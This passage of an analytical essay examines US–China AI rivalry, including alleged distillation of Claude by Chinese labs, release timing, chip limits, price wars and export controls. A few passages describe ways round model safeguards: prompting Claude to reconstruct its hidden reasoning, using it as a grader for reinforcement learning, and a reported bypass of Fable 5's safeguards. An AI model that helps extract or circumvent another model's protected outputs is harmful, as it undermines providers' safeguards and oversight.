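Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, account details that matched the profiles of lab staff, and reports from other companies, but it didn't publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls on chips and used the same announcement to argue that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But it named three companies and gave figures they could dispute. None had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. By October, according to Taboga, Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3. Chinese officials defended distillation in general, telling their American counterparts in July that it is a standard way to develop AI.

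The volumes differ too much to judge all three labs together. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. They might have improved a particular skill, but they can hardly account for a model like V4 Pro. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion. That is little compared with the trillions used in pre-training, but a lot for the later stages, when labs train models in skills such as coding.

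People with inside knowledge disagree about the overall effect. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation, which American security agencies publicly alleged in September, as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. Neither side offered a measurement. R1-Zero is hard to reconcile with the official's view, at least for early 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on public tests than on CAISI's private ones. Heavy distillation could explain the difference, because copied answers help most with familiar tasks, but ordinary tuning to public tests could explain it equally well.

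### Why copied answers may fail on long tasks

Taboga gives a technical reason to doubt that distillation alone could reproduce a frontier model. A student learns from situations that the teacher got into. Once it works alone, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and these lead to situations that its training data never covered. Suppose the student departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps. Over T steps, the chance of at least one departure is

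1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ,

which is close to εT while εT is small. With ε at 1%, the chance is 10% over ten steps, 63% over a hundred and 99% over five hundred. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job.

A departure does no harm if the model corrects it. Reinforcement learning gives a model the chance to learn how, because it trains the model on situations that its own errors produced. If the model recovers from nine departures in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error over a hundred steps falls from 63% to about 10%. The teacher's saved answers contain few examples of recovery, particularly if the developer kept only the successful ones.

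American labs also hide or summarise their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The resulting text may be a plausible story rather than the steps that led to the answer, but a model trained on it might still learn something.

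The argument is sound for a lab that only copies answers, but few labs would stop there. A developer can also have the student model attempt a task and the teacher model judge the attempt. The student then gets guidance on its own mistakes, which the copied answers didn't cover. Anthropic said that DeepSeek did a version of this by having Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 also counts against the view that Chinese models are mainly copies. Taboga notes that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test made up of long office projects. Moonshot must therefore have given it some ability to recover from errors, whether or not the company also used Claude's answers.

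### How distillation links the two sides' release dates

A Chinese lab that relies on distillation can't start learning from an American model until it can send that model questions. Suppose the Chinese lab takes 60 days to turn a new teacher's answers into its own release, and an American lab launches a better teacher every 90 days. The Chinese lab will then release a better model every 90 days, always 60 days behind. If the American lab speeds up to one launch every 60 days, the Chinese lab will also release every 60 days, without working any faster. If the American lab stops, the Chinese lab catches up with the last teacher and then has to find its own improvements. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned of this dependence.

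When an American lab spends time testing a finished model before launch, it also delays anyone who wants to distill it. Competitors may still learn from leaks about the model what is possible.

Distillation directly links the two halves of the cycle. When an American lab launches a better model early because of a Chinese competitor, that competitor can train on the model's outputs sooner. OpenAI's decision after R1 to show more of its models' reasoning similarly gave competitors more to train on.

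Real labs depend on American models much less than the lab in this example. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on the Artificial Analysis index 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Moonshot can hardly have planned, trained and tested its model in that time, so most of the work must already have been under way. As MiniMax's switch suggests, a lab can add a new teacher's answers to training it has already begun. That might improve the finished model without changing its launch date.

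### Chip shortages and R1's delayed successor

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to potential investors for almost four hours and gave an unusually detailed account of what holds Chinese labs back. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek didn't confirm it, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), said it had not verified the text. Huxiu, the Chinese business site that published the long version (虎嗅网, *梁文锋投资者交流会*, 2026), warned that speech-recognition software had produced it and that names and numbers might be wrong. But according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content. The main points are probably reliable, but the exact figures are less so.

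DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had. Liang estimated that the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. Training a model with 800 billion would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford this even if it spent all of its 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. In 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, the version published by Tencent's technology desk, he joked that his buyers would be doing superbly to spend even 20 billion yuan in a year, because chips were so hard to find at a reasonable price. The shortage also slowed research by limiting how many experiments his staff could run.

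Chips restrict some reactions much more than others. Taboga cites training costs of $5.576 million for R1's base model and $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, 512 chips would need 227 days for the base model but only 12 for the reinforcement learning. These figures exclude earlier research and failed attempts, and outside analysts doubt that they give the full cost. Even so, the ratio helps explain how DeepSeek answered o1 in 130 days. OpenAI had demonstrated a new kind of training, and DeepSeek could apply it to a base model it was building anyway. If o1's advantage had come from a base model ten times larger, DeepSeek could not have followed so quickly.

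DeepSeek wanted to release R2, the successor to R1, quickly but couldn't. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company had planned to release it in early May but now wanted it out sooner. For most launches, there is no such evidence of a planned date and a wish to beat it. Reuters described the hurry as an attempt to build on R1's success rather than to answer any particular American model.

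DeepSeek did not release R2 in May, but it released an improved R1 on the 28th. In June The Information reported that R2's launch had stalled because Liang was unhappy with the model's progress, according to a headline listed in the writer Gwern Branwen's *'DeepSeek' directory*. The Financial Times reported in August that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, that the attempt had failed, and that the company had gone back to training on Nvidia's. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its next major generation, in April 2026, 15 months after R1.

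American releases may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out in the spring of 2025, and a model that would have impressed people in February might have looked ordinary by June. That may be why Liang was dissatisfied, but the Financial Times' account of the chip problems is enough to explain the delay, and no public document shows which American models, if any, he had in mind.

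Serving a model also takes chips. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching K3 and lacked the capacity to offer the kind of generous access that OpenAI offered after R1. A stronger model from Anthropic the following week could not have changed that.

Chinese labs can still improve an existing model fairly quickly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. The shortage seems to limit how much each release improves more than how often labs release, and a lab facing it may respond to an American flagship with a better-trained version of its existing model.

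### What Chinese researchers say drives them

In one passage of 华尔街见闻's text, Liang put DeepSeek's lag behind the United States at 12 to 18 months, then at 6 to 12, and finally summed it up as two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power. He wanted to cut the lag to six months or even three, while using a larger fraction of US computing power. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he also ranked time second only to cost among the factors that decide competition between labs, because a few months either way could change the outcome. To shorten the lag, DeepSeek has to move faster whenever the leading US labs do.

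His larger goal doesn't depend on any American release. He told the investors that DeepSeek existed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly any intellectual work a person can, and that income from users and companies was a by-product. He had said something similar in May 2023, more than a year before o1, when he told the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves that his team had picked AGI as probably one of the hardest things it could do next (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). ChatGPT had come out six months before that interview, so it may have influenced the choice. But that would be a single influence at the start, whereas a cycle needs repeated responses.

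Liang's explanation of DeepSeek's prices also has little to do with American labs. He said DeepSeek sets API prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and sees no point in going lower because usage would barely increase. It launched V4 at a high price for fear of too much demand, then later cut the price to a quarter of that. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, describes this approach, with its low margins and open models, as restraint. But Liang was speaking to prospective investors, and "restraint" is a flattering description of a strategy that a chip shortage partly forces on him. Still, most founders in his place would have promised more revenue, whereas he told investors that DeepSeek would not fully commercialize for a long time.

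Labs in both countries may also choose the same goal independently. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Luo Fuli, who leads work on the phone maker Xiaomi's AI models, told a state-backed forum in March that "self-evolution", meaning AI that improves AI, would be the biggest trend of the next year. Anthropic's widely read announcement about the same prospect came in June, so she wasn't responding to that, but she may have been responding to earlier American statements. OpenAI had publicly set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher the previous autumn.

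Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip programs (kernels) for DeepSeek, made the bluntest statement in a personal blog post on 13 September 2026, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates parts of the post. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought slowing down, or even sabotaging the work, would change nothing, since other companies' models would still end his career. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

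Another of Liu's reasons was that he wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. He was most afraid of Anthropic, and compared the prospect of it controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with Liu, according to Zhang, who found the comparison abhorrent. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

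Liu is one employee, and he doesn't decide when DeepSeek releases anything. The companies he expected to carry on without him could be Chinese as easily as American, so only his other reason, distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI, ties his work to the United States. That distrust doesn't depend on their latest launches, so in Richardson's equations it would be a grievance, which is a constant term.

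## Competition within each country as the rival explanation

Most labs have close competitors in their own country. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, where people looking for a chatbot choose mainly between Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek and a few others. Labs may therefore react mostly to rivals at home and treat a foreign model as one competitor among many, which would weaken the case for a US–China cycle. If so, labs in both countries would release models and cut prices at much the same pace even if they couldn't see the other country's work.

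### Price wars in China

DeepSeek set off a price war in China when it released V2, an open-weight model, on 6 May 2024, eight months before R1. Within 16 days, six competitors had cut prices or set very low ones, according to *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* (KrASIA) and *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024). Prices below are per million tokens, and 1 yuan was worth about 14 US cents.

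| Date in May 2024 | Lab | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | V2 at 1 yuan for input and 2 for output |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 |
| 21, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite made free |
| 22 | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite made free, Hunyuan-Standard input cut by almost 88% |
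| 22 | iFlytek | Lower fees |

American prices don't explain this sequence. GPT-4 Turbo cost about seventy times as much as V2, and some Chinese labs had also been charging high prices. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng said he had set V2's price slightly above cost and was surprised by the response. He dismissed Zhipu's cut because it covered only an entry-level product. In his account, ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, which led the other large companies to follow.

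Liang thought the large companies were selling at a loss, since their models cost much more to run than his. If he was right, falling costs can't fully explain the cuts. KrASIA notes that these companies also use cheap models to attract customers to their cloud services, so they could recover the money there. A start-up without a cloud business had less reason to join in, and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI kept charging 20 yuan for its newest model.

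V2 may have affected only the timing of the price war. Fortune (2024) compared the price war with those in Chinese online shopping, consumer devices and electric cars, where companies also respond to competition by cutting prices drastically. With so many companies selling similar models, one would probably have cut prices before long even without V2.

Another round began in late May 2026, when DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi cut their prices. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Xiaomi made its MiMo V2.5 model 99% cheaper and that other labs followed. Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3. Alibaba offered 50% off Qwen3.7-Max, but it tied the discount to an annual shopping festival and might have offered it anyway. ByteDance introduced a smaller video model at half the price of the standard version, which is more a new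 product than a price cut. Analysts attributed the price war to falling costs and the similar abilities of Chinese models, explanations that don't require an American trigger.

### Launches around Lunar New Year

Chinese labs also responded quickly to R1. ByteDance updated its flagship model two days after R1's release, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max a week later, on 29 January 2025. That was the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, when most people in China are off work. *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (Baptista, 2025) treats the unusual date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. Alibaba can't have trained the model in the nine days after R1's release, but it may well have chosen the date because of R1. Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-Max with GPT-4o and Meta's Llama as well as with DeepSeek-V3, so it had American competitors in mind too.

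Some analysts saw a political motive in that month's Chinese launches. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, quotes a description of them as "coordinated psyops" against American announcements, above all Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. But President Trump presented Stargate on 21 January, a day after R1's release and about a week after MiniMax released its new models. Lim also mentions that companies may simply have wanted to release their best work before a long break.

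In 2026 the launches again clustered around Lunar New Year, which fell almost three weeks later than in 2025. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 12 February, ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on the 14th, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on the 16th, the eve of the holiday. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026) lists more launches from MiniMax, Tencent, iFlytek and others in the preceding week.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* calls the holiday a "Schelling point", meaning a choice that people converge on without talking because each expects the others to make it. In the usual example, two people must meet in a city but haven't agreed where, and both gain by picking the same place. The idea remains a hypothesis here, and it isn't obvious that a lab gains anything by launching at the same time as its rivals, who take some of the attention.

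A simpler explanation is that the holiday gives companies a large audience with free time. Alibaba began a 3-billion-yuan coupon campaign for its Qwen app on 6 February, and users placed more than 120 million orders in six days. ByteDance sponsored the state broadcaster's New Year gala and, as The Information reported, offered 100,000 prizes that included robots and electric cars. Qwen had 73.5 million users on 7 February, and Doubao had more than 144 million around the gala (Ruwitch, 2026). Use of the apps fell after the holiday. Qwen's surge came nine days before the release of Qwen3.5, so the coupons attracted those users without the new model. A company spending this much on a chatbot has good reason to update it at the same time, whatever its rivals do.

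That doesn't explain GLM-5 so well, because Zhipu designed it for programming and hoped to sell it abroad. Huang and Yang, in *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt AI model race ahead of Chinese New Year*, reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to launch before DeepSeek's next model, which the industry expected during the holiday. DeepSeek didn't release V4 until 24 April, more than two months after GLM-5. If the other labs did hurry, they were trying to launch before a Chinese rival. Zhipu also raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in the week it launched GLM-5, so a crowded launch season doesn't always make models cheaper.

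### OpenAI's "code red" and the autumn of 2026

The best-documented case of one American lab reacting to another followed Google's release of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT for eight weeks and postponed work on advertising and shopping features. Sun (2025) relays a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release up to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th. If the original date was between 15 and 31 December, the launch was 4 to 20 days early.

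OpenAI denied that Gemini 3 had determined the date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. That rules out a model built in response to Google, but OpenAI could still have launched it earlier because of Google. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, reports that Simo said the extra resources did speed up the launch.

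Altman said in the same month that OpenAI had also declared a code red over DeepSeek earlier in 2025, and that he expected one or two a year from then on. OpenAI therefore used the same emergency procedure for a Chinese rival and an American one in the same year. It released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but took 23 days to release GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3. However, R1 probably brought o3-mini's release forward by a few days at most. Gemini 3 may have brought GPT-5.2's release forward by more, and OpenAI also put other products on hold in response to it. The reaction to Google was probably larger, though the evidence for GPT-5.2's original December date comes from anonymous sources.

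OpenAI may also have overestimated the threat. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years before OpenAI's (Goldman, 2025).

Chinese labs clearly reacted faster and more strongly to each other than to American labs. Baidu answered Alibaba's price cut within four hours, and no Chinese lab is known to have cut prices by 97% or 99% because of an American model. The closest equivalent involving an American model is MiniMax's alleged switch to copying a new Claude model within 24 hours, but that concerned training data. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because American labs sell so little in China that Chinese companies have little reason to respond to their prices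 there.

By the autumn of 2026, releases were so frequent that almost any launch could look like a reaction to a rival in either country, so dates were weak evidence of either kind of reaction. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was out by late October, and Google made three Gemini 4 models generally available between 10 and 18 November. That is at least seven American models in eleven weeks. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia count of 16 models released by leading Chinese developers in September alone. If those 16 came at random times, the chance that at least one appeared in the three days before any given American launch that month was 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80%.

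### How share prices moved after R1 and Kimi K3

Investors had to judge which companies each Chinese model threatened. Taboga compares their reactions using the percentage change in closing price from the first to the last day of a short window. He chose 24–27 January 2025 for R1, because prices moved late, and 15–17 July 2026 for K3.

| Index or company (largest fall after K3 first) | R1 window | K3 window |
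|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| SOX (US-traded chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
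| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about costs. If a lab could train and run a strong model so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips, so Nvidia fell 17.0%. K3 was expensive, and investors mainly learned from it that one more company could supply a near-frontier model. That hurt other companies supplying such models. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax's M3 had been the only open one that accepted images and video directly.

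This contrast supports the domestic explanation less than it seems to, because part of it comes from which companies were listed at the time. Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed until January 2026. R1 might have hurt them just as much a year earlier, but they had no share prices in which to see the effect.

The windows also differ in length. The R1 window, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, covers one trading day, while the K3 window covers two. Taboga also doesn't adjust for movements in the wider market, which a standard event study would do. A rough adjustment is to subtract the change in the Nasdaq 100, which leaves Nvidia 14 percentage points behind the index after R1 and 1.5 points behind after K3. Compared with other chip companies in the SOX index, Nvidia did 7.9 points worse after R1 but 1.2 points better after K3. The difference between the two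 episodes remains after these adjustments, and K3 looks even less like bad news for Nvidia in particular.

Other events could have moved prices in both windows. Companies were reporting earnings during both, and the K3 window also included the chip sell-off and the renewed fighting with Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% on 17 July despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. Taboga warns that such events could have either exaggerated K3's effect or hidden part of it, so the price falls do not set an upper limit on that effect.

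Two further complications that Taboga doesn't list increased the supply of Zhipu shares shortly before K3. A ban on early investors selling their shares ended on 8 July, and its end was due to triple the number available for trading from about 11.7 million, according to FT Chinese's *From scarcity to execution*. Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) reported that the price then rose 13%. On 13 July the law firm Linklaters (2026) announced its part in Zhipu's sale of $4 billion of new shares.

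The shares were also unusually volatile. They had jumped about 70% in one week in February, and by 12 June they were 45% below a peak reached two weeks earlier, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). At times the market valued Zhipu at more than $127 billion, about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue of $106 million, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, even modest doubts about future growth can cause a large fall. K3 still probably caused much of the drop, because Zhipu and MiniMax fell together just after it appeared. Goldman Sachs linked both falls to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese lab could stay ahead, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*.

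The larger companies don't fit a simple national pattern. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell an average of 3.8% in the K3 window, while Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi rose an average of 0.6%. Taboga interprets this to mean that a company's other businesses matter more than its nationality, since Alibaba can earn money from cloud customers even if they prefer another company's model.

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, not what labs do. Zhipu's shares could fall 35% without Zhipu changing a price or a launch date, and a lab could rush out a model without its share price moving. Investors can also be wrong. They sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they feared weaker demand for chips, but its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

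### How a foreign model can start a domestic contest

Domestic and foreign explanations can both be true, because one foreign model can set off a series of reactions between companies at home. Suppose a Chinese model leads American lab A to cut its price by $1. Lab B ignores Chinese models but matches half of every cut that A makes, and A matches half of every cut that B makes. A's total cut is then a = 1 + 0.5b and B's is b = 0.5a, which gives a = $1.33 and b = $0.67. Half of the combined $2 is a direct response to the Chinese model, but none of it would have happened without that model. B's managers could truthfully say they were responding to A, even though their cut was also an indirect reaction to the Chinese model.

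OpenAI's price cut in July 2026 probably made it harder for Anthropic to raise the price of Sonnet 5. Competition among Chinese labs can also affect American labs, even if no Chinese company is targeting an American one. When Chinese labs cut prices to take customers from one another, their models also become cheaper for American developers, who can then put pressure on American labs.

Chinese labs also measure their models against American ones even when their immediate rivals are Chinese. ByteDance released an update two days after R1 and claimed it beat OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test, and it compared Doubao 2.0 with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reports that heads of Chinese start-ups said in June 2024 that the price war at home would help close the gap with the United States. China Daily, which published the article, is state-owned,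 and the executives had an interest in making a costly price war sound useful. Still, the launches are consistent with the view that American models influence what Chinese labs try to build, while Chinese rivals have more influence on release dates and prices.

Chinese products that face American competition only abroad would help separate the effects of American and domestic competition. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is unavailable in China but competes with Zhipu's coding subscription elsewhere. Suppose Anthropic improves Claude Code, and Zhipu then cuts the price of its subscription by 10% in China and 30% abroad. Lower costs or domestic competition could explain a 10% cut in both markets, and the additional 20 percentage points abroad might be a response to Anthropic. Researchers would still have to check that another Chinese lab hadn't cut its foreign prices first.

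For American labs, the equivalent comparison is between customers who can use Chinese models and customers who can't, such as agencies whose rules forbid them. If prices fell equally for both groups, American competition or lower costs could account for the whole change. Public price lists can't separate the two groups, because a lab that cuts its standard price in response to Chinese competition cuts it for everyone. Privately negotiated contracts would be more informative. Internal records of OpenAI's two code reds in 2025 would also help, because they could show how many people were reassigned in each one, what work was delayed and which launch dates changed.

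## How governments react to the other country's models

A government that restricts chip sales because a foreign company has released a strong model is reacting to a firm, whereas a strictly state-to-state reaction responds to the other government's policy. On 22 June 2026, for example, China's commerce ministry banned sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. The ministry said it was countering Washington's expansion of its list of Chinese military companies, according to China Daily's *China bans dual-use item sales to 10 US companies* (2026).

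Most AI measures are harder to classify because a government may also be responding to a domestic model or political dispute. As with the labs' launches, a plan that predates the rival's action is better evidence of motive than the reason officials give afterwards.

### Measures after DeepSeek R1

The Stargate data-centre project was under way before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so it was not a reaction to that model, although President Trump announced it the next day. Press reports of an OpenAI project with that name go back to March 2024, and builders were already working on the first site, in Texas, when Trump made the announcement. Stargate was also not much of a government measure, because most of the promised money was private.

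On 27 January, seven days after DeepSeek released R1, Trump called the model's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. According to Just Security, the release was widely described as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Trump's remark did not commit the government to any action, and he also said that cheaper AI would be good for the United States.

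On 17 February, 28 days after R1's release, Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. It was Xi's first comparable meeting since 2018, and he used it to reassure private business in general after years of harsh regulation. If any model influenced the meeting, it was a Chinese one. R1 may be why Liang was invited, but he had already attended a meeting with China's premier on 20 January, before the model made him famous.

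The limits on Nvidia's H20 chip are more plausibly a reaction to R1. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier US export controls, and Chinese companies used it to run trained models. On 9 April, 79 days after R1, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. According to Nvidia's filing, officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and did not mention DeepSeek. R1 probably helped officials who already wanted the restriction argue for it. But the US had been tightening its chip controls since October 2022, and the Biden administration had announced another set of rules a week before R1, so the government might have restricted the H20 even without R1.

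In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which China had restricted in April, two days after Trump announced new tariffs. This exchange was between the two governments, and it gave Chinese labs access to more chips while their models were improving. Chinese models were therefore probably not the administration's main concern.

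In July 2025 the two governments published AI plans three days apart, the United States on the 23rd and China on the 26th. Neither could have drafted its plan in reply to the other's. The American plan was due by 22 July under an order Trump had signed in January, and China presented its plan at an annual conference in Shanghai. But parts of the American plan did respond to Chinese models. It encouraged American open-weight models and directed the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for censorship and political bias. The department's testing centre, CAISI, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, about eight months after R1's release.

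### Washington restricts Anthropic's models

The Information reported that in April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Fortune (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which labs could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it more broadly. On 9 June Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos with added safeguards.

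Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the order to Reuters, whose report, published by AsiaOne as *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), called it a major escalation. Earlier export controls had focused on chips and chipmaking tools, not on the use of AI itself.

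China was part of the official reason for the order. Freifeld, who reported on a copy of the letter for Reuters, wrote that Lutnick warned of military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern obtaining the models. But a US company prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Nobody has reported that the letter mentioned a Chinese model or policy.

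The order was also far broader than a concern about Chinese spies required. Harvard Law Review notes that one of the rules the department cited applies to military-intelligence users from specified countries, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. As Mayer Brown explains, this contradicted three advisory opinions the department had issued between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office called the action a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole American industry.

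A domestic dispute might explain some of this. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before they restricted it. Their fear of Chinese spies was presumably the same on 9 June as on 12 June. The reported way around the safeguards was new, so it explains the timing better than anything China did.

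Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June. As conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

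### Beijing discusses limits on its own models

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The article, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), cited three people who knew of the talks. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. The talks covered both closed and open models, though the limits might apply only to future ones. Officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

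The timing suggests a reply to the American order of 12 June, and *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) describes Beijing as mirroring Washington. But meetings held "over the past month" could have begun several days before that order, and Chinese legal experts had already proposed a similar system at a round table in May. According to a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court, cited by Potkin, basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or within China. The American order didn't prompt these proposals, though it may have given them more weight with officials.

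Mythos is another possible cause. Two of Potkin's sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that it could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) reported similar fears in August, shortly before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump. Such fears could explain efforts to repair Chinese software or build a Chinese equivalent. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, publicly argued for building one, and his company presented two such models in late June. But keeping Chinese models away from foreigners would not stop an attack using Mythos. That restriction would make more sense if Mythos led officials to see advanced models as strategic assets that a state should not give to its rivals.

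Beijing had been tightening control of its AI companies before Mythos. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began investigating the deal in January, about three months before Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos, and in April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. China also tightened its rules on foreign deals involving technology and data in early June. The government evidently had its own reasons for keeping companies and technology at home, and Mythos and the American restrictions may later have added to them.

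Potkin's sources were anonymous, and neither agency involved commented. No Chinese official publicly gave Mythos or the 12 June order as the reason for the talks. If Mythos did prompt the talks, the response took one to three months.

### The September advisory on distillation

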